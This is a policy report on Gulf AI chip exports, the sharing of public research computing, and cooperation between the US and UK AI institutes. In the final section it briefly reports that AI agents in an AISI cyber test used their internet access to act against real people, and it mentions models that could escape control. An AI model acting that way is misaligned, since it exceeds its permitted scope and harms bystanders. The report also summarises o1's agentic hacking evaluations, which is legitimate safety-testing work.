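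If a 5-gigawatt campus can run 2.5 million chips, each chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts would serve about 100,000 chips. Deliveries of 500,000 chips a year would take up another gigawatt of capacity each year and fill the campus in about five years.

Two kilowatts is probably too low. Just Security equates 35,000 GB300s with a 100-megawatt data centre, or about 2.9 kilowatts each. Humain expects to fit about 27,000 chips into 84 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which works out at 3.1. A figure of 3 kilowatts changes the totals considerably:

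| | At 2 kW per chip | At 3 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first 200 megawatts | 100,000 | 67,000 |
| Chips in Stargate UAE (1 gigawatt) | 500,000 | 333,000 |
| Chips in the full campus | 2.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Years to fill it at 500,000 chips a year | 5 | 3.3 |
| Power for G42's approved 35,000 | 70 megawatts | 105 megawatts |

Both columns assume that the 5 gigawatts is the whole site's electricity supply, not just the computing equipment's share, that every chip goes to the campus, and that none wears out or becomes obsolete in the meantime. Later chips will probably each draw more power and do more work, so a campus could hold fewer of them and still compute more. "Chip" is also ambiguous, because a complete GB300 unit contains two graphics processors, so a count of units could be half the count of processors.

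On either assumption, G42's 2025 allowance would fill only a third to a half of the first two buildings. The remaining chips must come from American companies or from G42's own purchases since July. Electricity could later become a tighter limit than chips. Running at full load, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) compares this to a quarter of the country's current demand.

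### Who controls the campus

G42 is building the site, but much of the computing on it will belong to others. The G42 press release *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* (AAP) describes Stargate UAE as a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. Stargate accounts for only a fifth of the planned campus. At the unveiling, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick promised that American companies would operate the data centres and manage the cloud services. G42 also wants chips of its own, which was the obstacle to agreement in the 2025 talks.

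Physical access ultimately depends on the host. An American operator can lock its server halls and vet its staff, but Emirati police and soldiers have authority over the site. The operator can more easily keep control over customers, because it decides who gets an account and can close accounts from abroad.

Model weights are harder to protect. A company serving its model from Abu Dhabi must load the weights onto machines there. It can encrypt them in storage and restrict logins, but the machines must decrypt them to run the model. A thief with access to the hardware or a dishonest administrator might then copy them. The company's most reliable protection is to keep its most valuable models at home and run only weaker ones abroad.

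Washington has more power over future supplies and services than over chips already delivered. It can refuse licences, spare parts and repairs, and it can order American companies to stop work. If those companies operate the machines, service could end within hours. Chips that G42 owns and runs itself would keep working for years, though they would gradually age and fail, because Washington cannot control them remotely unless they are built to report or limit their own use.

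The UAE has little protection if the United States cuts off its chip supply. That supply depends on a regulation that the Commerce Department can change on its own, unlike the UAE's civil nuclear programme, which rests on a binding 123 agreement from 2009. The law exempts export controls from advance notice and public comment, so Commerce issued the July rule without either, and a later administration could reverse it just as quickly.

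TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes the considerable concessions G42 has already made for its access. G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat. By February 2026, G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American officials see who was using its clusters. After the July rule, Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

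TNW overstates the case when it argues that American ownership would turn a licence into a property right, because American companies in the UAE depend on the same list and Commerce can remove a name from it. G42 has been looking at alternatives to Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, but those it works with, such as AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, are American too. They would help if Nvidia ran short of chips, but not if Washington stopped the trade.

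### How diversion happens, and what checks can catch

Diversion means passing controlled chips, or access to them, to a user or for a use that the agreement does not allow. In the simplest cases, a buyer with permission resells the hardware, or a front company orders it and ships it on. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, describes the networks that smuggle chips as pervasive and very hard to fight. But chips are hard to steal from a large campus, because they sit in heavy racks with their own cooling, and an inspector who compares serial numbers with delivery records will notice if any are missing.

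A Chinese company can use chips in Abu Dhabi without any going missing, by renting time on them through a subsidiary, a reseller or a shell company whose real owner is hidden. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department reminded exporters that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence to buy advanced chips, wherever those companies are located. Renting compute abroad is generally legal for them, and in the UAE the main obstacle had been the conditions in export licences. Just Security points out that recipients on the July list no longer need licences, so those conditions no longer bind them.

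Approval does not override the rules on forbidden end uses and end users, such as weapons programmes. Exporters also break the law if they go ahead despite "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation. BIS keeps export control staff in the UAE to work with local authorities.

Each kind of check catches something different:

- **Customer checks** compare a client's name, owners, address and payments with sanctions lists and company records. They catch careless evasion but can miss a well-built shell company or an honest client who sublets its access.
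- **Physical audits** count chips and confirm where they are. They say nothing about who has logged in.
- **Usage records** can show a supposed retailer running thousands of chips for weeks, a pattern that suggests a training run. They cannot prove what the model is for, and they are only as reliable as the operator that keeps them.

G42's answer to the remote-access problem is a monitoring system it calls a common operating picture. According to the embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and confirm in real time that only authorised customers are using it. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised it to Congress as a voluntary framework. In April 2026, the department's account of a working group meeting still described G42 and its partners as "exploring" the system (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI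 Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026), though a separate secure environment at G42 was already running.

The Senate Democrats object that G42 is helping to write the standards for judging its own conduct. They also cite reports that American intelligence found G42 had supplied technology China used to improve its missiles, and that the company moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm rather than giving them up. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. If he is right, a voluntary system may be enough for now, since G42 has a strong incentive to behave well before April 2027. Once its access is permanent, that incentive will be weaker and no licence conditions will hold the company to its promises.

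### The arguments for and against exporting

Supporters of the exports worry that China may become the supplier if the United States refuses. After the 2023 restrictions, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR. The American Security Project argues that the restrictions gave China influence over the region's AI industry, and that Chinese systems installed there could be used for surveillance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes allowing the exports as "Compute Diplomacy", in which access to chips binds partners to American technology.

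The UAE's behaviour gives this argument some support. Al Otaiba has said that the country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. Yet G42 removed Huawei's equipment while it was still hoping for a licence for top Nvidia chips, well before it had one. The United States had influence because it was withholding the licence, and it would lose much of that influence by granting permanent permission. A turn to China is also less of a threat than it sounds, since China relies on weaker chips and would struggle to equip a 5-gigawatt campus while supplying its own companies.

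The other attraction is revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that his company could have spent the money from lost foreign sales on jobs and research in the United States. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* describes the policy as a gamble that such gains will outweigh the greater risk of technology reaching adversaries, and leaves open whether they will. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* adds that American AI companies want the Gulf's abundant capital and energy.

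Critics fear that Washington will lose control of the technology. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in July and no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia, apart from the reported promise that G42 would become an American company. It also warned that the American government now has less visibility and legal authority if someone tries to steal model weights in the Gulf.

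The UAE could also misuse the chips itself. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or war. The July rule makes this risk more pressing, because it lets the Emirati armed forces buy AI chips without a licence and sets no expiry date.

Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. The Senate Democrats say this deal and later American decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the implication, saying the United States wanted to export AI chips in any case, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. The suspicion still matters to the UAE because it gives a future administration a reason to review the permissions.

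The case for selling some chips seems stronger than the case for selling them without conditions. Licences that limited remote access and came up for renewal could let American companies earn most of the revenue and Washington keep most of its influence. The expiry date for G42 preserves part of that influence, but the July rule dropped the licence conditions before G42's monitoring system had been shown to work.

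### The Saudi arrangement

Saudi Arabia received the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42 in November 2025, but it has no equivalent of the July rule, so its buyers still depend on licences. Just Security expects the kingdom to ask for the same treatment. The UAE announced one giant campus under a government framework, whereas Saudi Arabia has relied on a single company, Humain, which signs separate deals with many American firms. Humain belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and has partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud division, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft and xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

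Humain is targeting 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, but its confirmed steps are smaller. Some Nvidia chips arrived in December 2025, and by the end of August 2026 a system of AMD chips was serving customers (TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). In October Humain announced plans for another 84 megawatts of Nvidia equipment, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). It has since arranged new loans (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)) and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

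The 84 megawatts would be 1.4% of the 2034 target. But Humain's smaller projects depend on fewer things going right at once, and a company that adds a few tens of megawatts for a customer it has already signed loses less if Washington delays the next licence.

### Data centres in the Iran war

The war with Iran began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched airstrikes and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again around the end of July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

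Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, but no strike on it is publicly known. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site's supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE is revising the plan. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest of the campus would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and chambers inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review.

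The war has also weakened the Gulf's commercial appeal, which rested on speed. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to a model by two contributors to the Just Security article. In the same model, a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year would together probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. Staff may also be harder to find, since only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there and many of the rest could leave.

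Iran attacked Gulf states because of their ties to Washington, and the UAE's help in the same war became one of the official reasons for its promotion to A:5. The attacks give the United States a reason to keep essential computing out of range of Iranian missiles, however quickly the host can supply power. Spreading the campus across several sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would also give inspectors more places to visit and make it harder to combine all the chips for a single training run.

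## Sharing publicly funded research computing

Companies own most of the compute on campuses like the one in Abu Dhabi and sell it to customers. Governments also pay for computers, mainly for scientists who can't afford commercial rates, and can lend a partner time on them. The chips stay in the lender's country, so it needs no export licence and can close a foreign user's account within minutes. Britain groups its AI machines in the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a partnership between federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, says it has supported more than 800 projects since it began as a pilot in 2024.

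### Four ways to share

| | Who pays | Who chooses projects | Where the data sits | Who may log in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal time | Each government, for its own machine | The host, usually through its existing review | On the host's machine | Foreign users who pass the host's checks |
| Joint call | Both governments | One panel | Wherever the winning project runs | Members of the winning teams |
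| Joint purchase | Both, in agreed shares | A joint board, or each country for its own share | At the shared machine's site | Users from both countries, under common rules |
| Purchased cloud time | Governments, or a company that donates credits | Whoever holds the credits | In a company's data centre | Anyone the account holder admits, within the company's terms |

Trading computing time is the easiest form of sharing to arrange, since each country already has a machine and a way of choosing projects. It is most useful when the machines differ. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan for public computing up to 2030, lists access to "architectures not currently available in the UK" as one aim of foreign partnerships. The host still controls its own machine, and under *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for proposals from the British research funding body UKRI, officials can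 pause any project for urgent national needs.

A joint call spares applicants a second review panel that could block the project. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a similar scheme, the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI controllable. According to the UK government, the project is guided by one expert advisory board and offers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Canada contributed C$1 million of the C$29 million total, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

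Joint purchase suits partners that want a machine neither would buy alone. In Europe the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers with European Union and national money. Britain is a member, and according to the Roadmap, this membership and Britain's place in the EU's research programme have given British researchers access to some of the world's largest machines. But the country that hosts a shared machine gets the skilled jobs and physical control.

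Governments can provide cloud time without building a machine. Britain plans to buy some for AIRR to cover surges in demand. Companies also donate it, as in October 2026, when Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and others gave $2.4 billion of AI tools and compute credits to an American government science programme (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Once the credits run out, the researchers have no machine to use.

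### What the American and British plan has delivered

The United States and Britain chose to combine joint funding calls with reciprocal computing time in their Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding MoU that Washington suspended three months after signing it. According to the White House text, their science agencies intend to support research in fields such as biotechnology, cancer medicine and fusion through joint funding and "the allocation of compute via existing peered processes", where "peered" presumably means peer-reviewed. The text names NAIRR and AIRR as sources of the computing time.

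Those existing processes largely exclude researchers in the partner country. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, the pilot's call for proposals, invites applications from "US-based researchers and educators from US-based institutions". AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A team in Texas therefore cannot apply directly for time in Bristol. UKRI welcomes collaborations and asks for checks on foreign ones, so the team could perhaps join a project with a British leader, but this was already possible without an agreement between governments.

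The two countries also choose projects differently. The NAIRR pilot reviews proposals every month and awards computing time for a year. UKRI has applicants score one another's proposals, uses a partial lottery among the better ones, and leaves the final decision to its own staff and the technology department. A joint scheme would have to reconcile these methods or set up a new one.

Neither government appears to have announced awarding computing time on the other's research resource under the deal. The closest result is the fusion supercomputing partnership of September 2026, which covers two laboratories in one field.

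### Britain's agreements with Canada and France

Britain and Canada had made a similar plan in January 2024. In a memorandum of understanding, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), their technology departments agree to work together on access to computing, its environmental impact, joint research and skills. They promise only to explore opportunities for access. The memorandum has no legal force, creates no financial obligations, and leaves resources and timing to be decided later. The two governments were still working out how the sharing would operate when their ministers signed it, according to The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI*.

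In May, Britain's AI institute promised more specifically to share its priority access to AIRR with its Canadian counterpart for joint research, as set out in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). This avoids the eligibility problem because the institute already has machine time set aside, so Canadians need not go through an open competition. Neither government seems to have published how many hours the Canadians have used.

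The compute MoU led to another in November 2025, when Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, signed one with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada after 18 months of talks. EPCC (2025) describes a 2026 programme of knowledge exchange on choosing users, scheduling jobs and protecting data, and a chance for each side's staff to join the other's review committees. The announcement mentions no shared machine time. Better scheduling wouldn't give Canadian scientists access to British machines, but it can be valuable, because a large machine that sits idle for a few per cent of the year wastes more computing time than most projects need.

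Britain has committed £900,000 to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's work with the French computing agency GENCI, according to HTN's *British French collaboration to tackle women's health challenges and infectious disease* (2026). Part of this work concerns federated learning, in which each centre trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Hospital records, for instance, can then stay in the country that collected them, although the shared changes may still reveal something about the records. Abecassis and colleagues cite the partnership as showing that countries can already pool compute without pooling sensitive data. The University of Bristol's *UK-France Summit* more cautiously describes the partners as agreeing to collaborate "in assessing" the method.

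### What 5% of Isambard-AI would buy

Suppose Britain went further and gave a partner 5% of Isambard-AI, its most powerful public computer. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, in 1,362 units of four, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

- 5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million chip-hours a year
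- 5% of 47.7 million = 2.39 million chip-hours

Repairs and idle time would reduce this somewhat. The partner could take its share as 272 chips all year or as the whole machine for 18 days.

Several developers have published how much computing their work used. *LinMix* (2026), an academic study of how to mix training data, counts all the computing used, including failed jobs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adapting an existing model to Indian languages on H200 chips, which are similar to Isambard-AI's, and leaves out discarded runs. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian model trained mostly on older A100 chips. *Apertus* (2025) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describe a large Swiss model and its update, both trained on the same type of chip as Isambard-AI's.

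*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 57 million hours on A100 chips. Isambard-AI's GH200 chips are faster, so they would need fewer hours. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Swiss team performed 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations in 6 million GH200-hours, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At that rate, training GPT-4 on Isambard-AI would take about 18 million chip-hours.

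| Work | Chip-hours | What the 5% share would cover |
|---|---|---|
| *LinMix*, whole project | 51,000 | 46 such projects a year |
| Adapting a model to Indian languages | 53,000 | 44 a year |
| *EngGPT2* | 250,000, mostly A100 | At least 9 a year |
| *Apertus 1.5*, logged training only | 2 million | One, in 10 months |
| *Apertus*, largest model | 6 million | One, in 2.5 years |
| GPT-4 | 18 million (converted) | One, in 7.5 years |

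The figures for the larger models are optimistic. The Swiss team's figure of 6 million hours excludes failures and downtime. Its more realistic estimate of 90 days on 4,096 chips comes to 8.8 million hours, which would use up 3.7 years of the share. For the update, the whole project was allocated 9 million hours, more than four times the hours logged for training.

A 5% share would therefore support a good deal of university research. A partner could adapt open models to its own languages, train small models from scratch, analyse medical images or study how models fail. UKRI awards between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours to each project in its current call. The share could support 47 projects of the smallest size, but one of the largest would use more than half of it.

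The share would not be enough to train a frontier model. Even all of Isambard-AI, running for a year at the Swiss team's rate, would perform about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. In 2024 several governments used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny of the largest models. The whole machine would need almost two years to reach that threshold, and by then the model would be far out of date. At the €2 per chip-hour that *EngGPT2* assumes, the share is worth about €5 million, roughly a hundredth of the cost of the leading training run of 2025.

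Britain intends to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, from 21 to 420 exaflops, a measure of calculations per second. If it succeeds, 5% of AIRR in 2030 will equal its entire 2025 capacity. But Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold each year, or about 80-fold over five years. A fixed percentage of AIRR would then support much more research but still fall further behind leading training runs.

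### Opening the Genesis Mission to Australia and Britain

The United States has far larger public machines to share. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers and laboratories into a platform for AI-driven science. By December the department had agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

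*Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) proposed giving Australia and Britain similar terms. The two countries are America's partners in AUKUS, a defence pact that covers submarines and, under its "Pillar II", technologies such as AI and quantum computing. AUKUS already runs joint military trials, but Pillar II gives the partners no right to use the Department of Energy's computers. American companies get access through Cooperative Research and Development Agreements, contracts that set out who owns the results, what may leave the laboratory and how to keep it secure. Sofi wants Congress to extend the authority for these agreements to cover allied governments.

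Under his scheme, projects in agreed defence priorities would have advance approval. Officials would review exploratory work case by case, and the department would notify Congress of very large allocations. Each ally would have its own agreement with the United States, which would provide for monitoring, ban passing results to third countries and set terms for ending the agreement. Common AUKUS rules would link the agreements when all three countries worked together.

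Some of the obstacles Sofi names are partly technical, although he says the barrier "isn't technical". Australia would have to put data such as its navy's sonar recordings on American machines. He would extend the department's existing logins, audit trails and secure compartments to cover the data, and add safeguards to stop the United States from looking at it unilaterally. Those safeguards would be hard to guarantee, because ordinary training exposes the data to whoever controls the hardware, just as running a model in Abu Dhabi exposes its weights. Australia could check the audit trail, but would rely on American staff to keep it accurate.

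On intellectual property, he proposes that models trained on an ally's data should belong to that ally, subject to the export rules that already apply to joint defence work. This is clear enough when one country supplies all the data, but it gives less guidance when a model is trained on Australian and American recordings together, and such training is one of the main reasons to pool data. Start-ups also worry about American export law. Australian quantum companies such as Q-CTRL and Diraq sell to banks as well as armed forces, and might have to separate the two businesses to comply, with harsh penalties for small mistakes.

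Classified work adds delays because the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances and must vet each researcher twice. Family or educational ties to a country of concern can delay vetting further. Sofi also mentions Australian doubts that research would be safe from American politics. Britain's experience with the Technology Prosperity Deal has since made those doubts harder to dismiss.

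Three months after Sofi's article, Washington admitted its first foreign partner, Japan. According to the US Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), each country plans to spend $500 million over five years if its legislature provides the money. Eleven joint teams will work on fusion, quantum science, biotechnology, materials, particle physics and automated laboratories, with access to the department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

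The Japanese partnership shows that the United States will open these machines to an ally that brings money and its own supercomputer. It doesn't settle the harder questions in Sofi's proposal, since none of the announced fields is explicitly military. The funding is also uncertain. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the head of Genesis, Darío Gil, was rebutting reports in November 2026 that his office was diverting research funds to the programme. That dispute matters to a foreign partner whose budget depends on annual votes in Congress.

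### Pooling among many countries

Two proposals go beyond sharing computing time and would have a group of countries build frontier models together. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized powers to do this without the United States or China. They propose a few core sites to bring enough talent together, with other computing spread among the members. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and would receive licences to the models in return. The project's leaders would make day-to-day decisions independently, because earlier multinational ventures lost time seeking consensus.

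The partnership would rely mostly on European hardware. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, over four times as many as Isambard-AI, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. But publicly funded researchers already use Jupiter, and a project that took it over for months would displace hundreds of smaller ones. The memo concedes that the partnership would depend on American chips for now, so Washington could still restrict its growth.

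Belfield would put the United States in charge of a joint project in which it, its allies and the leading companies build very large computing clusters and train frontier models. His preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined in three tiers. Countries that paid more got more of the technology, more chance to bid for contracts and earlier delivery. He prefers this to the usual comparison with CERN, the European physics laboratory, because frontier AI has military uses and the models would be targets for theft. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

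Belfield compares his allied project with a purely private one and a purely American one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The peacefulness ranking is especially open to doubt, since China might find an alliance that combines all its rivals' resources more alarming than a single American project.

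The proposals differ mainly on whether allies can rely on Washington. If they can, Belfield's version is stronger, because it includes the United States, which has most of the compute. The suspension of the British deal over unrelated trade disputes favours the proposal by Abecassis and colleagues, under which members would own the models whatever happened in Washington.

### Two partners or twelve

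Two governments can settle practical rules much faster than a larger group can. The United States and Japan went from a statement of intent in January 2026 to a billion-dollar programme in June. If every member of a group has to recognise every other member's security clearances, twelve countries need 66 bilateral agreements, while two countries need only one. A common treaty would reduce the paperwork, but each member would still have to trust the weakest vetting system in the group. Two partners can also tailor the exchange to their needs. For example, one could give the other time on a chip it lacks in return for access to its medical data.

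Two countries struggle to cover large fixed costs. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading AI cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, which is $10.3 billion each if split evenly between two countries and $1.7 billion each among twelve. Britain has set aside up to £2 billion for all its public research computing until 2030, so it could just about afford a twelfth if it gave up most of its other computing plans, but nowhere near half. A two-country project would also lose half its funding if either government withdrew.

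A pair that includes the United States could afford a cluster on that scale. But American companies own most of the country's compute, and Washington would hardly need the smaller partner's money. The partner would get better access to frontier AI, on terms that the United States could change.

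## Joint institutes, shared model testing and fellowships

Two governments can share expertise by testing the same model, funding joint projects or sending young researchers to each other's laboratories. This costs a few million dollars a year, far less than a computing cluster. The main arrangements differ in who pays and who is in charge.

| Design | Example | Who pays | Who governs | Who employs the staff |
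|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired national institutes | The British and American AI institutes | Each government, for its own | Each government, for its own | Each government |
| Binational foundation | BIRD, an American-Israeli fund | Both governments, equally | A board with equal numbers from each country | The companies that win grants |
| Twinned universities | Two American-Japanese pairs | Mostly companies | The universities | Each university |
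| Joint centre between rivals | US-China Clean Energy Research Center | Each government and its partners, for their own side | Ministers, with a director from each country for every research group | Universities, laboratories and companies in each country |

### Paired national institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency. The two governments announced them in November 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes" and renamed both in 2025.

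The institutes' partnership dates from an MoU of 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to develop a shared approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and "explore personnel exchanges". They would share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* was firmer about staff, listing "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities.

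The emphasis had changed by September 2025, when the two countries signed their Technology Prosperity Deal. According to the White House's summary, the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership on metrology (the science of measurement), standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanges of talent. The description no longer included the word "safety", and neither did the institutes' names. This may matter less than it seems, because measuring what a model can do is much the same work whether or not it is called safety.

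Neither government appears to have published how many staff have moved between the institutes. Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety research in May 2024. They were still "exploring staff exchanges" when they renewed it in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The institutes soon went further on testing than the MoU required. They examined two models before release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and then OpenAI's o1, which the company released that December.

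Each institute ran its own tests on o1 and consulted the other about methods and findings. Staff began with a set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults, because the early version of o1 often mishandled its software tools. They adjusted the prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tests, fixed more faults and ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

In many of the tests, o1 worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and a list of tools, then ran its commands in a sealed virtual computer and returned the output until o1 solved the task or ran out of steps. The American team gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency then reviewed the transcripts.

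| Test | Run by | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | US | 45% | 35% |
| British hacking challenges, "technical non-expert" level, same measure | UK | 79% | 90% |
| British hacking challenges, "cybersecurity apprentice" level, same measure | UK | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
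| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The comparison models were two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1 a score of 36% at the apprentice level, but the technical report gives 46%. The lower score would put o1 ten percentage points behind the best comparison model instead of level with it.

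In the American hacking test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error on each score is about eight percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence of an advantage is better for one narrow skill, cryptography. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

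The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before o1's release but cautioned that the results did not show whether the model was safe to release. The version they tested lacked some of the final safeguards, and they had limited time. The American team also tested o1 on biology questions, where it performed about as well as the comparison models. Britain chose not to publish its own biology findings.

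One benefit of the partnership was shared software. For this test, the American team rebuilt the public hacking benchmark to run on Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes now use Inspect. Common software makes results easier to compare, but the two teams gave o1 different tasks, so they could not check whether they would get the same score on the same test. Running even ten identical tasks in both laboratories would have given some indication.

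### Access to unreleased models in 2026

By late 2026, the two institutes worked together largely through the companies whose models they test. OpenAI says it works voluntarily with both, including on joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* listed as a partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently CAISI's latest name.

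No published agreement gives either government a right to test models that the other country's companies withhold from the public. AISI has no legal power to demand models and relies on companies to provide them voluntarily. The American government showed twice in 2026 that it could interrupt this supply.

In June Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models. About two weeks later Washington let the company supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

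The second interruption affected AISI directly. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic withheld its new Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering that week's launches.

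A senior American official said that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). This concern is serious because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each extra tester is another place from which it could leak or escape control. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

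But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and they are exposed for longer if British testers have to wait. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, but that is the time between the two press reports, so AISI may have gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer.

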